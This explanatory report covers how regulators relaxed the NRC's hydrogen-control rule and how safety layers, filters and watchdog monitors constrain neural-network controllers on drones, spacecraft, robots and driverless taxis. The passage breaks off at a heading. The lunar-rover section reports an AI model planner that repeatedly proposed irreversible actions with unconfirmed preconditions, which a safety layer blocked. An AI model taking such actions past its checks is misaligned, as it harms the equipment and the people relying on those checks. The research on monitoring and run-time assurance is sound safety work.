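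In 2000, the NRC had not set out when operators would have to put the restraints back. Under its procedure, operators may have to reassess an approved pipe if they later modify the plant, but the procedure does not cover what to do if someone finds a kind of damage that the approval ruled out. Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls for operators to monitor the effects of a change, but the NRC issued it after amending General Design Criterion 4. When the FAA shortened the permitted ETOPS diversions of some Boeing 787s in 2018, it gave airlines three days to comply. Putting the restraints back would have taken much longer, because workers would have had to install them in radioactive areas. The restraints would also have covered the welds that inspectors now most needed to see.

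## Hydrogen control in reactor containments

The NRC also used a pipe break to decide how much hydrogen a reactor's containment building had to handle. Overheated fuel produces hydrogen, which can burn or explode. From 1978, the NRC's hydrogen rule, 10 CFR 50.44, made operators plan for a small, slow release, and many installed machines called recombiners to remove the gas. In 2003 the NRC dropped recombiners from the rule because research had shown that the dangerous releases were too large and fast for them to handle. Eight years later, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings at Fukushima in Japan, and critics asked whether the NRC had made a mistake.

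### Slow and fast releases

Reactor fuel sits inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. If the fuel loses its cooling water and becomes very hot, the zirconium reacts with steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts produces about 44 grams of hydrogen. The reaction also gives off heat, which speeds it up. Radiation also splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, but this takes days.

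The 1978 rule dealt with a design-basis accident, one that the plant must be built to survive. In this accident, a pipe breaks, but the emergency cooling works and most of the cladding stays intact. According to *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003), the NRC multiplied the hydrogen from such an accident by five as a safety margin, so operators had to assume that 5% of the cladding would react.

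Five months later, in March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and about 45% of its cladding reacted. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen burned inside the containment and raised the pressure by about 28 pounds per square inch. The containment was designed for roughly twice that and survived. The NRC's safety factor of five was too small by a factor of nine, because it applied to a much milder accident.

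The NRC's *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020) reports that in simulations of a severe accident (one that melts the core) at the Surry plant in Virginia, the reactor vessel produced between 250 and 600 kg of hydrogen, with an average of about 400 kg. The fast phase typically came one to two hours after the first hydrogen appeared. The table scales these results to other amounts of cladding and assumes the gas spreads through 50,000 cubic metres of air, about the volume of Surry's containment. It ignores steam and assumes that no hydrogen burns.

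| Share of cladding that reacts | Hydrogen | Share of the containment's gas |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1978 rule) | 36 kg | 1% |
| 45% (as at Three Mile Island) | 325 kg | 7% |
| 55% (average for Surry) | 400 kg | 9% |
| 83% (high estimate for Surry) | 600 kg | 13% |

Hydrogen needs to make up about 4% of the air before it can burn. In a building this large, the release assumed in the 1978 rule would not reach that level until radiation had produced more hydrogen over the following days.

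Recombiners suited this slow build-up. They draw in air from the containment, heat it until the hydrogen combines with oxygen to form water, and return the rest. A typical unit treats about 100 cubic feet (2.8 cubic metres) a minute and would need about 12 days to treat the whole containment volume once. In the two hours in which a severe accident might release most of its hydrogen, it would treat less than 1% of the air. The alternative was a purge system, which vents the gas outdoors along with some radioactive material.

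### What the NRC dropped, relaxed and kept

After Three Mile Island, the NRC added new protections and kept the existing ones. In 1981 it ordered operators of boiling-water reactors with the two smallest types of containment, Mark I and Mark II, to fill the containments with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn. It also required recombiners at plants that had relied on purging. In 1985 it added requirements for two other fairly weak types, the Mark III for boiling-water reactors and the ice condenser for pressurised-water reactors, which uses baskets of ice to absorb steam. Both had to cope with the hydrogen from 75% of the cladding. Their operators installed igniters, which deliberately burn the gas before much of it can collect.

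The NRC then paid for nearly two decades of research on melting cores. In a feasibility study in 2000, its staff used the results to assess how likely a large release of radioactive material would be if a core were damaged. Their goal was to keep that chance below about 1 in 10 when hydrogen was taken into account. They found that hydrogen from a design-basis accident did not threaten any type of containment. Hydrogen from a severe accident could destroy the weaker types, but the nitrogen or the igniters prevented this. The remaining types, large dry and sub-atmospheric containments, were big and strong enough to survive without special equipment.

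Recombiners therefore gave almost no protection in either kind of accident. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* explains that for the first 24 hours after core damage begins, either there is more hydrogen than the recombiners can handle or the nitrogen has already made the hydrogen harmless.

| Requirement | Decision in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Plan for hydrogen from 5% of the cladding | Dropped |
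| Recombiners and purge systems | Dropped |
| Hydrogen and oxygen monitors | Kept, but ordinary commercial models allowed |
| Nitrogen in Mark I and II containments | Kept |
| Igniters in Mark III and ice-condenser containments | Kept |
| Mixing of the air, so that hydrogen cannot collect in pockets | Kept |

The NRC still required monitors because operators use them to judge how badly the core is damaged and whether to vent the building. But the nitrogen and igniters work without a monitor, so the NRC no longer required the most expensive grade of instrument. It also allowed operators 90 minutes instead of 30 to start a monitor. In training, some operators had found that the earlier deadline distracted them from more urgent work.

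The argument is weakest for the period after the first day. In a nitrogen-filled containment, radiation gradually produces oxygen, and after about 3.6 days there may be enough for the hydrogen to burn. A recombiner could help prevent this, but the NRC relied instead on the operators, who would have time to vent the building or find another solution. Their instructions for doing so were part of a voluntary industry programme, so the NRC replaced required equipment with an optional procedure, although Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives preference to engineered systems. NRC inspectors have since begun to check how plants maintain these instructions.

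### What the change saved and what it risked

The NRC estimated the savings over 35 years, the average remaining life it assumed for a plant.

| Change | Saving per plant | Plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper monitors | $517,000 | 103 | $53 million |
| No recombiners, Mark I and II | $438,000 | 30 | $13 million |
| No recombiners, all other types | $450,000 | 73 | $33 million |

Only the Mark I and II plants faced a measurable increase in risk. To estimate it, the staff used Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, and multiplied the frequency of the relevant accidents by the radiation dose that people within 50 miles would receive. They counted only accidents in which the core melts but the containment is still intact after a day or more:

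- Failures inside the plant: 2.57 per million years × 182,000 person-rem = 0.47 person-rem a year
- Fires: 4.69 per million years × 74,500 person-rem = 0.35 person-rem a year

The total was 0.82 person-rem a year (the person-rem is the same unit as the man-rem used for pipe restraints). At the NRC's rate of $2,000 per person-rem, this was worth $21,300 per plant. Property damage added $1,300.

This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the containment always bursts without recombiners and never bursts with them. It also uses the dose from a containment that fails within about 12 hours, when the fuel is more radioactive than it would be days later. Earthquakes made up about three-quarters of Peach Bottom's estimated core-damage frequency but added nothing to this estimate, because in those accidents the containment would have failed before a recombiner could matter.

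Workers, however, would no longer have to maintain recombiners in radioactive areas. The staff valued this at $23,000 per plant, which would offset the added risk to the public. That figure is uncertain because it rests on a guess that workers spend a quarter of their maintenance time close to the recombiners. But even without any benefit to workers, the added risk to the public would have to be about 19 times the estimate to outweigh the money saved.

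Bob Christie, a consultant who petitioned the NRC in 1999 to change the rule, argued that dropping recombiners would make plants safer because operators would not have to start them in the first hours of an accident. The staff agreed this was possible but could not quantify the benefit. They rejected some of Christie's other requests, including one to drop the monitors altogether.

### Three reviews and a vote

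The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, reviewed the change three times. In its first letter, *Proposed Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR 50.44* (2000), the committee agreed that parts of the rule had little or no safety benefit and recommended going ahead. But it wanted the NRC staff to explain more fully how they had calculated the probability of a large release and which accidents contributed most to it. This was a reasonable request because the whole argument depended on those numbers.

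The second letter, *Proposed Rulemaking for Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR 50.44* (2001), supported the draft but advised against fixing the 75% figure in the rule while research on the weaker containments continued. The committee preferred to put the figure in guidance, which is easier to change, but the NRC kept it in the rule. The third letter, *Draft Final Risk-Informed Revision to 10 CFR 50.44* (2003), recommended approval.

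Most of the public comments came from organizations that would benefit from the rule. *Final Rulemaking* (William Travers, 2003), the paper the staff sent to the commissioners with the rule, lists 14 commenters. Seven were plant operators, two were vendors and two represented groups of utilities. Only three were from outside the industry: two private citizens and one campaign group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service.

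The campaign group argued that the change benefited only the operators' finances, rested on limited data from Three Mile Island and weakened defence in depth. The NRC replied that it had much more evidence than one accident, and that defence in depth does not mean keeping every piece of equipment forever. A company that sold monitors warned that commercial models might fail in the radiation and airborne particles of a severe accident, just when operators needed them. The company clearly stood to gain from selling the more expensive kind, but its point was fair. The NRC answered that the rule still required monitors to work in those conditions, and that inspectors could penalise operators who bought unsuitable ones.

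The group's best objection was that the igniters need electricity. If a plant lost all its alternating-current power, they would stop working in the containments that could not survive without them. The staff had identified this problem in their 2000 study but moved it into a separate project so that it would not delay the rule.

All three commissioners voted for the change in August 2003. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2003), Edward McGaffigan complained that it had taken far longer than planned, although it was "supposed to be the easiest" of the agency's risk-based revisions. He also hoped that the NRC would soon require additional protection for the ice-condenser and Mark III plants. The commissioners thus approved the part of the study that saved money before deciding on the additional protection, which would add costs.

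### The explosions at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down over the following days. Hydrogen explosions destroyed the upper parts of three reactor buildings between 12 and 15 March. Within weeks, the *New York Times* reported that the United States had dropped a rule meant to prevent such explosions.

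The criticism was understandable but mostly mistaken. The reactors had Mark I containments filled with nitrogen, and the hydrogen exploded after leaking into the surrounding reactor buildings, which contained ordinary air. Recombiners connected to the containments would have been far too slow and would have had no power. Keeping the old American rule would not have prevented a similar accident in the United States.

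The explosions did expose a gap in both versions of the rule. When the NRC compared the old and new rules, it looked at whether hydrogen could burst the containment from within. It did not consider hydrogen that escapes from an overheated containment and explodes in a neighboring building, where it can injure workers and wreck the equipment they need to cool the reactor.

The NRC responded with new requirements instead of restoring the old ones. In March 2012 it ordered all plants to prepare for a long loss of power, and operators of ice-condenser and Mark III plants arranged backup electricity for their igniters. In June 2013 it ordered Mark I and II plants to install strong vents that could carry hydrogen safely out of the building during a severe accident.

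### The petition for stronger rules

In October 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC to strengthen 10 CFR 50.44. It argued that a severe accident could produce more hydrogen than all the cladding would by reacting with steam, because other metal parts in the reactor also react with steam. It asked that every plant be able to control the largest possible amount of hydrogen. It also asked for tougher monitors that would start sooner, and for new analyses to show that containments and igniters would work.

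The NRC rejected the petition in 2020, nine years after receiving it. It had reviewed hydrogen control as part of its response to Fukushima and concluded in 2016 that no further rules were needed. For large dry containments, the NRC cited the Surry simulations, in which hydrogen never caused an early failure. Accidents that produce the most hydrogen also tend to produce a lot of steam, which stops the hydrogen from burning. These containments should also withstand about three times their design pressure. In ice-condenser plants, early failure occurred only when the igniters were off, and only during the first burn.

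The results for Mark III plants were less reassuring, because the simulations produced as much hydrogen as would come from about 90% of the cladding reacting, and the rule makes operators plan for only 75%. The NRC did not dispute the gap, but answered that even with the larger amount, the risk to people nearby was far below its safety targets, so a stricter rule would bring no substantial benefit. This may well be right, but the petitioners wanted equipment that could handle the worst case, and the NRC replied that the worst case was too unlikely to justify the equipment.

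Relaxations are hard to reverse because the NRC generally has to show a substantial increase in safety before it can impose new equipment on an existing plant. To drop the requirement for recombiners, it had to show instead that the public would still have adequate protection and that the savings were worthwhile. The NRC may therefore let operators remove a device with a modest safety benefit and then be unable to require it again. For example, the NRC acknowledged that recombiners or vents in the buildings around the containment could prevent some explosions, but it judged the benefit too small to require them.

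There is good reason to treat operators this way, because they can't plan if the rules change with every new study. But it means the NRC should be more confident when it drops a rule than the first test requires.

### Why France chose differently

The NRC's argument against recombiners applied to the slow, electrically heated kind. A newer type, the passive autocatalytic recombiner, needs no power or operator. It contains plates coated with a catalyst such as platinum or palladium, on which hydrogen and oxygen combine without outside heat. The heat from the reaction draws more air through the device.

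In June 2001 the French regulator ordered Électricité de France to install these devices in all its pressurised-water reactors by the end of 2007. Each plant needed about 40 to handle a severe accident. Belgium and Germany had also begun installing them before Fukushima, and Japan and South Korea began afterwards.

A citizen commenting on the American rule asked why the United States was removing recombiners while France was adding them. The NRC explained that the two regulators made different assumptions about how much hydrogen an accident would produce, how much could safely build up, and whether stray sparks would burn it off early. They also set different standards for the containment. Experiments can help settle most of the differences in assumptions. The containment standard is a choice about how much risk to accept, so both countries could be right on that point by their own standards.

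The NRC's review of the passive devices was not entirely impartial. In December 2001 the commissioners asked the staff to explain why installing them "would not pass a cost benefit test", which assumed they would fail it. The NRC has been stricter with new reactors. Since 2003 it has required new designs similar to today's reactors to handle hydrogen from all of the cladding, and either to keep it below 10% of the air or to fill the containment with an inert gas. One approved design, the Economic Simplified Boiling-Water Reactor, uses both nitrogen and passive recombiners.

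### Relaxation by presidential order

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations. In it he set a goal of raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and accused the agency of guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the cost. The NRC was given nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. It proposed a revision of its reactor rules in July 2026 as part of this work, but may not finish it by the deadline. The hydrogen rule is in the same part of the federal regulations, so the rewrite could affect it, but the 2003 requirements stay in force unless a final rule changes them.

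The 2003 change and the 2025 executive order both aim to remove unnecessary burdens, but the NRC made the 2003 change after research had improved its understanding of hydrogen. That research suggested that recombiners were useless, and it also showed that igniters were essential and might need backup power. If the results had been different, the NRC would have had to keep the recombiners. The executive order sets a direction and a deadline for revising the whole rulebook before anyone has restudied each hazard.

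A change in policy can still be a legitimate reason to relax a rule. No experiment can show how much risk a society should accept in return for cheaper or cleaner electricity, and elected governments are entitled to decide that. If strict rules keep coal and gas plants running, they may also cause deaths that a reactor regulator does not count. Changing a rule on the basis of evidence is also slow. Even in the easiest case, almost four years passed between Christie's petition and the final rule.

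Changing a policy on acceptable risk does not change the risk itself. An agency that relaxes a rule for policy reasons should state how much extra risk it is accepting, as the NRC did when it estimated that removing recombiners would increase risk by 0.82 person-rem a year. A tight deadline or a weaker review makes that harder. The same executive order directed the NRC to cut the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires.

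If the NRC does reopen the hydrogen rule, its existing research would support some changes much better than others. An operator of a large dry containment could argue for dropping the hydrogen monitors by citing the 2000 study, which found that they contributed nothing to the risk estimates for such plants. The same study is evidence against removing the igniters from ice-condenser plants, so an operator who wanted to do that would have to explain why the study was wrong.

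## Safety layers around learned flight and robot controllers

The NRC could relax its rules on pipes and hydrogen because engineers understood how steel cracks and how igniters burn gas, but nobody can explain a neural network's decisions in comparable detail. Engineers still want to use neural networks to steer spacecraft, drones and robots because they can learn tasks that are hard to program by hand. They usually train a network by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions in a simulator, scores the results and adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. To keep the vehicle safe, they add a safety layer, a component outside the network that can block, change or replace its outputs. The layer enforces hazard-specific rules, such as a speed limit near obstacles, which engineers may want to relax as they learn more about the vehicle.

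### From Simplex to a single filter

A safety layer that monitors a controller during operation and steps in when necessary is a form of run-time assurance. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known design called Simplex, which runs two controllers side by side. One performs well but is hard to verify, and may be a neural network. The other is simpler and conservatively designed. The designers also work out a "recovery region", the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe. If the vehicle reaches the edge of this region, the simple controller takes over. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

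Suppose a neural network is flying a delivery drone towards a building, and the drone's fallback controller can only brake in a straight line. Before each command takes effect, a monitor calculates whether the drone would still have room to stop afterwards. If it would, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the fallback controller brakes. The designers don't have to prove anything about the network, but they do have to show that the monitor, the fallback controller, the brakes and the sensors all work.

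Designers can give each hazard its own monitor and fallback. Each pair is easy to check, but two fallbacks may conflict. If one turns the aircraft left to avoid a building and another prevents left turns to keep it out of a no-fly zone, the designers need a further rule to decide between them. Switching to a fallback can also interrupt the mission more than necessary. Many spacecraft have a crude fallback called safe mode, in which they turn their solar panels to the Sun, contact the ground and stop working on their task.

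The alternative is a single filter that enforces all the limits at once. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the action that minimises (action − requested action)²

so that, for every limit, rate of change of the margin ≥ −k × margin

The first line selects the permitted action closest to the network's output. The second caps the rate at which the vehicle may use up its remaining margin, in proportion to how much is left, so the vehicle can approach a limit but not cross it. The constant k sets how quickly it may approach.

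*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robots that avoid obstacles. Suppose the margin is the distance to a wall and k is 1 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 m/s from 2 metres away, and at up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre away. If the network outputs a command of 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it when the robot is 2 metres away, the filter reduces only the speed towards the wall, to 2 m/s.

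The US Air Force Research Laboratory used both designs in its three-year STARS programme, which trained networks to fly one satellite around another and inspect it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven limits on the inspecting satellite. For example, it must slow down as it approaches the other satellite, keep its sensors pointed away from the Sun and stay charged. It must also stay on paths where it would drift clear if its thrusters failed. A filter enforces most of the limits, and a switch handles those that do not fit the filter's mathematics, such as total fuel use.

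In the STARS tests, the networks and most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, fast enough for ten decisions a second. Speed matters because a filter that solves an optimisation problem at every step might be too slow for the modest processors on spacecraft. The team also tested the system with drones that imitated satellite motion, and it completed its task within its limits despite real-world disturbances.

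The programme's prototype control screen lets operators change a limit's value, change its priority, or switch it off. This is useful when a mission changes, but it also lets an operator relax a safety rule in seconds, with less review than a reactor operator needs to replace a heater. The Shuttle's booster manager showed the danger of this when he waived his own launch constraint six times. A safer version would let operators tighten limits freely but require a second person's approval to loosen them.

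### Relaxing a braking limit

Suppose that the drone's designers first assumed it could brake at 4 m/s², a cautious figure chosen before they had good measurements. The safety layer then sets the highest permitted speed at

√(2 × braking rate × distance)

At 50 metres from an obstacle, a lower bound of 4 m/s² on braking deceleration gives a speed limit of √(2 × 4 × 50) = 20 m/s. If later tests support a lower bound of 5.5 m/s², the limit rises to √(2 × 5.5 × 50), or about 23 m/s.

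The new deceleration figure has to be a lower bound rather than an average, because a drone that brakes worse than average could hit the building. The tests must therefore include the heaviest parcel, worn rotors, a cold or nearly empty battery, rain, a strong tailwind, and stops from at least 23 m/s. By the formula for clean trials, the engineers would need about 3,000 such stops, all at 5.5 m/s² or better, to be 95% confident that 999 in 1,000 will reach that figure.

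| Actual braking rate | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Stopping distance from 23 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 66 m |
| 5.5 m/s² | 36 m | 48 m |

If the drone's braking ever falls to 4 m/s², it can still stop in time under the old limit, but under the new one it hits the building at about 11 m/s.

The old figure also made up for things the formula leaves out. A drone has to tilt backwards before it can brake, which might take half a second. At 20 m/s it covers 10 metres in that time, then needs another 36 metres to stop, which leaves it 4 metres from the building. At 23 m/s it covers 11.5 metres before it starts braking and hits the building at about 10 m/s, even though its brakes perform as tested. If the engineers include the delay in the formula, the permitted speed is only about 21 m/s, and most of the benefit of the better braking data disappears. They also need an allowance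 for errors in the measured distance, which the old figure may have covered without anyone noticing.

Other limits in the filter can also make the new figure unattainable. If air resistance is ignored, a drone must tilt about 29 degrees to brake at 5.5 m/s² while holding its height, but only about 22 degrees to brake at 4 m/s². If the filter also limits the tilt to 25 degrees, the drone can brake at no more than about 4.6 m/s². Tests with the tilt limit switched off would not reveal this. The drone's engineers would have to work out which limits in the filter depend on each other, as the lightning panel did for its rules.

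### Could a status check replace the limit?

A self-test reporting that the network is running normally wouldn't be enough reason for the drone's operators to delete the speed limit. The test can confirm that the processor works, that the network's data are intact and that its commands arrive on time, but not that the commands are right. In the rover's terms, q could be almost zero while h1 stayed high.

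A network can run without any fault and still be wrong about unfamiliar input. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, give the example of a vision system trained on summer images, which may behave differently when the leaves change colour. They also warn against relying on a network's own confidence estimate, because it can be high even when the network is wrong about conditions it was not trained on. A second copy of the network would not help, since it would make the same mistake.

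A more useful status check would test whether the network is still operating in conditions it can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that designers write down the conditions each learned component depends on. The component would have to report an "unknown" or "degraded" status when those conditions no longer hold.

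Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe a check of this kind, called a watchdog, in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. The watchdog is a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to predict how well it will perform. They tried it on data from a small satellite whose network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

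Before the flight, the team tested the network in increasingly realistic stages. They ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the satellite's type of processor connected to a simulator, and eight that added its attitude-control hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in how pointing commands were calculated, and showed that the commands came too often for the satellite to settle between them. The team fixed such problems on the ground. After the flight, simulations that started from the satellite's actual position closely matched its behaviour in orbit.

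During the flight, the Sun moved towards the target direction, and the network turned the sensor away. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the sensor no longer met the 30-degree requirement, although it stayed far enough from the Sun. The watchdog's prediction had begun to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier.

This result is promising, but it comes from one event, in which the satellite lost pointing accuracy but not safety. The watchdog also rated the situation as similar to the simulations used to build it. The flight therefore did not test whether the watchdog would raise an alarm in an unfamiliar situation, which a replacement for the drone's speed limit would have to do. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using watchdogs alongside enforced limits, not instead of them.

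### Evidence from outside the old limit

The drone's flight records have the same gap as the rover's driving record. If the safety layer has never allowed more than 20 m/s at 50 metres from an obstacle, the records contain no examples of the drone flying at 23 m/s that close to an obstacle. The training data may have a similar gap, because a network trained behind a filter never carries out the actions the filter blocks.

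Engineers can fill part of this gap without risking a crash. For example, they can fly the drone over an empty field and have it brake for a simulated obstacle. They can then raise the limit in small steps, and stop if the braking distances no longer match the predictions.

Retraining can also invalidate evidence the engineers already have. Jackson and colleagues point out that statistics from past driving no longer count once developers change the code. The same reasoning applies to a retrained network, which may behave differently in situations the old one handled well. STARS researchers and a team at Stanford proved that a small network would always dock a simulated spacecraft without crashing, from any starting point within a set area. But the proof covers only that network, so it may not hold after retraining. The method also works only for fairly simple problems.

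The braking tests remain valid after retraining because they measure the drone and its fallback controller, not the network. This is a strong reason to keep the speed limit in a separate layer. But the engineers still have to check how often the retrained network outputs an unsafe speed command. If it does so ten times as often, any weakness in that layer becomes about ten times as dangerous.

Some researchers now train the filter as well. *FAITH* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests of one such filter, a new controller trained with the filter fixed performed about as well as the original controller and filter. This suggests that evidence about a learned filter can still apply after the controller changes. But a learned filter also loses much of the advantage of Simplex, which relies on a protective part simple enough to verify.

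### Controllers that depend on their filters

A network trained with a safety layer may perform badly without it. During training, the layer corrects dangerous commands before they cause harm, so the network may never be penalized for them. To study this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers, ten for each combination of task and method, and tested each one 100 times, with and without its safety layer (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022).

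One task was to dock a simulated spacecraft. The permitted speed fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres from the target to 0.2 m/s at the end. In some versions of the training, the network's score also dropped slightly each time the safety layer intervened.

Yang and colleagues studied the same question in 2025 with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They used 1,000 random layouts. One version of the training penalized the network for unsafe requests.

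| Task and training | Success with the safety layer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions, with penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions, with penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Robot and obstacles, no penalty | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Robot and obstacles, with penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

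A robot trained without any filter or penalty succeeded 51.4% of the time, so training with the filter alone left the network worse at avoiding obstacles by itself. Penalties reduced dependence on the filter in both studies but did not always remove it. Hamilton and colleagues found that this dependence varied by chance between controllers trained in the same way, so engineers have to test the particular network they plan to use.

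Yang and colleagues treat the last row as support for running their robots without a filter, partly because noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter difficult to use on a humanoid robot. Their robot climbed stairs 30 cm high without one. But this relaxation raised the failure rate in the simulated task from 1.0% to 7.3%. That might be acceptable for a robot that stumbles on a step, but probably not for a drone near a building.

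Other researchers consider a network's dependence on its filter harmless as long as the filter stays on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) makes this assumption explicitly, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that a filter need not reduce the performance a network can eventually reach. Both arguments assume that the filter works. If it fails, the network is the only protection left, and a network that depends on the filter protects poorly. A safety case should therefore not count the filter and the network as two independent protections unless engineers have tested the network without the filter.

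The network's dependence on the filter also matters for smaller relaxations. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in service, because the network learns to choose actions that the filter will not override. Raising the drone's braking figure from 4 to 5.5 m/s² changes the filter, so the engineers would have to test the network with the new filter, and perhaps retrain it, even if the braking data are excellent.

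### A lunar robot that checks before it acts

The drone's safety layer assumes that the measured distance to the building is correct. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a safety layer receives wrong information. In their simulations, a rover repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an unoccupied Moon base, following plans that an AI model writes while the rover works. Two of the rover's actions are irreversible. Pulling a module out of a powered unit ruins the connector, and the rover can't take back cargo it has handed over.

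They compared three rules for when the rover may carry out a planned action. Each action has preconditions, such as an empty shelf for the cargo.

| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (K-replanner) | Confirm every precondition | Confirm every precondition | None |
| Permissive (FF-Replan) | Go ahead unless one is known to be false | Go ahead unless one is known to be false | About 7% |
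| Mixed (the new method) | Go ahead unless one is known to be false | Confirm every precondition | None in 21,000 |

The permissive rule is the "Prove It's Dangerous" approach that led to the loss of Atlas/Centaur-67. The mixed rule relaxes the strict one by requiring proof of safety only where the rover can't undo a mistake. In separate runs with a detailed simulation of the rover, the typical mission under the mixed rule took 1.10 times as long as the fastest successful run, compared with 1.50 times under the strict rule. The extra check before an irreversible action usually took less than six seconds.

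The detailed runs also showed that the AI model often needed the check. In 58 runs under the mixed rule, it proposed an irreversible action with an unconfirmed precondition 19 times during normal work, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The safety layer held back all 23. Under the permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which were hazardous.

The 21,000 clean trials assume that every observation is sound. Huang and colleagues prove that under this assumption, no plan, however bad, can lead the rover to take an irreversible action with a false precondition. The trials are therefore mainly a check on the software. To see how far the assumption can fail, the researchers made some of the sensor readings wrong at random:

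- With error rates from 0.1% to 2%, there were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials.
- With 5% of readings wrong, 2 of 1,000 trials had a hazardous action.
- With 10% wrong, 4 of 1,000 did.

The simulated rover's own error rate was 0.72%, so the method appears to have some margin. But only 1,000 of the clean trials used the 2% error rate, too few to rule out a hazard rate of 0.3% by the 3/n bound. That is higher than the rate observed when 5% of readings were wrong. Random errors are also easier to cope with than common-cause failures, such as a low Sun or a layer of dust that spoils many readings at once.

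The mixed rule also depends on someone correctly listing the irreversible actions in advance. The researchers count driving as reversible, but in 2009, as they mention, the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust of soil during a drive, and months of commands failed to free it. The list would have to treat driving on such ground as irreversible.

### Aviation guidance in late 2026

Aviation regulators have published guidance on machine learning, but the industry does not yet have a finished standard for it. Grosvenor and colleagues cite 2024 and 2026 documents from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and a 2024 document from the FAA, and describe them as concept papers and roadmaps. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are still developing a joint standard for building and checking AI for aircraft.

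According to Grosvenor and colleagues, these documents agree that designers should put a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, hold it within hard limits and keep a person supervising it. Grosvenor and his co-authors work for a company whose own product follows this pattern, so they have an interest in presenting it as the consensus. They acknowledge that the documents do not add up to a single system of certification. The FAA was similarly cautious with an airspace management system it introduced in September 2026, which uses AI but leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

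A reactor operator who wants to relax a rule can look up how large an increase in risk the NRC will consider. But until SAE and EUROCAE finish their standard, a company that wants to raise the speed limit that a safety layer enforces on a learned aircraft controller will probably have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on how much testing is enough and how much to repeat after retraining.

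## Driverless taxis

Taxi companies already use learned controllers to carry passengers with nobody on board to take over, while aircraft makers are still waiting for a finished standard on machine learning. The taxi companies began with conservative rules that required a human safety driver behind the wheel and kept the car within a mapped area, away from motorways and bad weather. Most of these rules protect against many hazards at once, unlike a stand-off distance from a cloud. A safety driver can correct mistakes that the designers never imagined, so a company that removes the driver needs evidence about the whole task of driving.

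### How Waymo lifted its limits

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, first removed the driver and then widened the range of places and conditions in which its cars could drive. In 2017 it began running cars with nobody behind the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide roads and little rain. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Most passengers could not ride on motorways until November 2025.

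California controlled these steps through permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the cars for stated conditions, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In 2021 the DMV let Waymo's rival Cruise run a commercial service without drivers in parts of San Francisco, only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at up to 30 mph. Waymo could drive at up to 65 mph but needed a safety driver. In August 2023 the commission let both companies charge for driverless rides in the city at any hour.

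Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its software is ready. According to its safety website, it tests each version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operation. It separately checks that this process is adequate using a safety case, whose top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. In one test, engineers compare the software's reactions with those of a model human who is sober and always watching the danger. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The website gives no numerical pass marks for a release, so outsiders can't check Waymo's decisions as they can check a reactor operator's request against the NRC's limits.

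Remote staff have partly replaced the safety driver. They don't steer, but a car can send them a request for help in a confusing situation. This protection can fail when a single event affects many cars at once. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at the same time that some waited in the road, and Waymo suspended its service.

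### The crash record

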